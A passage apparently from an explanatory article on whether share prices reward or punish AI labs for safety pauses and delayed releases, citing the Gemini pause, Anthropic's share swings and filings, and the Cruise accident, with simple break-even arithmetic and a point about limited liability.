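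Only the Gemini pause and the Recall delay were precautions against harm, in a broad sense, and neither concerned catastrophic risk. Alphabet's shares fell after the pause, and Microsoft's didn't move after the delay. Two cases are too few to support a conclusion, and the Gemini case is ambiguous because investors may have objected to the faulty images rather than to the pause.

Nobody appears to have measured how the share price of SpaceX or Anthropic has reacted to a safety incident, a pause or a delayed release since the companies listed. Anthropic's shares have swung widely for other reasons. They fell 6.6 percent on 24 November, when the Nasdaq fell 1.4 percent, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026), and rose 8.3 percent on 3 December. If the price typically moves by 6 percent a day for unrelated reasons, a single 3 percent reaction to a safety announcement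 would be indistinguishable from ordinary movement. To detect an average reaction that small, researchers would need about (2 × 6 ÷ 3)² = 16 similar announcements.

Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit reports. Rijo found a new passage in the November filing in which the company said it might "imminently" reach the point where AI dramatically speeds up its own progress, a threshold in its safety policy. The shares still opened 34 percent above the offer price. An announced delay should move the price less if buyers took these warnings seriously, because the price would already allow for some delay, but it could come as a shock if they skipped the risk factors.

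### When the price could reward caution

A serious accident would also cost shareholders money, so investors should sometimes welcome a delay. In October 2023, for example, a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless car business, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the business. Alphabet's Waymo, which had expanded more slowly, kept operating and growing.

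Suppose a delay would cut a lab's value by 2 percent, while an accident would cut it by 30 percent. The delay benefits shareholders if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 6.7 percentage points (2 ÷ 30). A month of testing might achieve that when a model has a known and serious flaw, but probably not when the testers have only a vague worry.

Investors also have to believe the estimate. They learn of a delay at once and can work out the lost sales, but they never see the accident it prevented. A lab could help by publishing what its testers found, though an alarming result might lower the share price further. Edmans's patient shareholder would have to understand the tests well enough to keep the shares anyway.

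Even a perfectly informed market would undervalue caution about the worst risks, because a share can't fall below zero. Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion at its record close. An accident that did $5 trillion of damage could cost its shareholders at most $1.6 trillion, so the share price would reflect less than a third of the harm.
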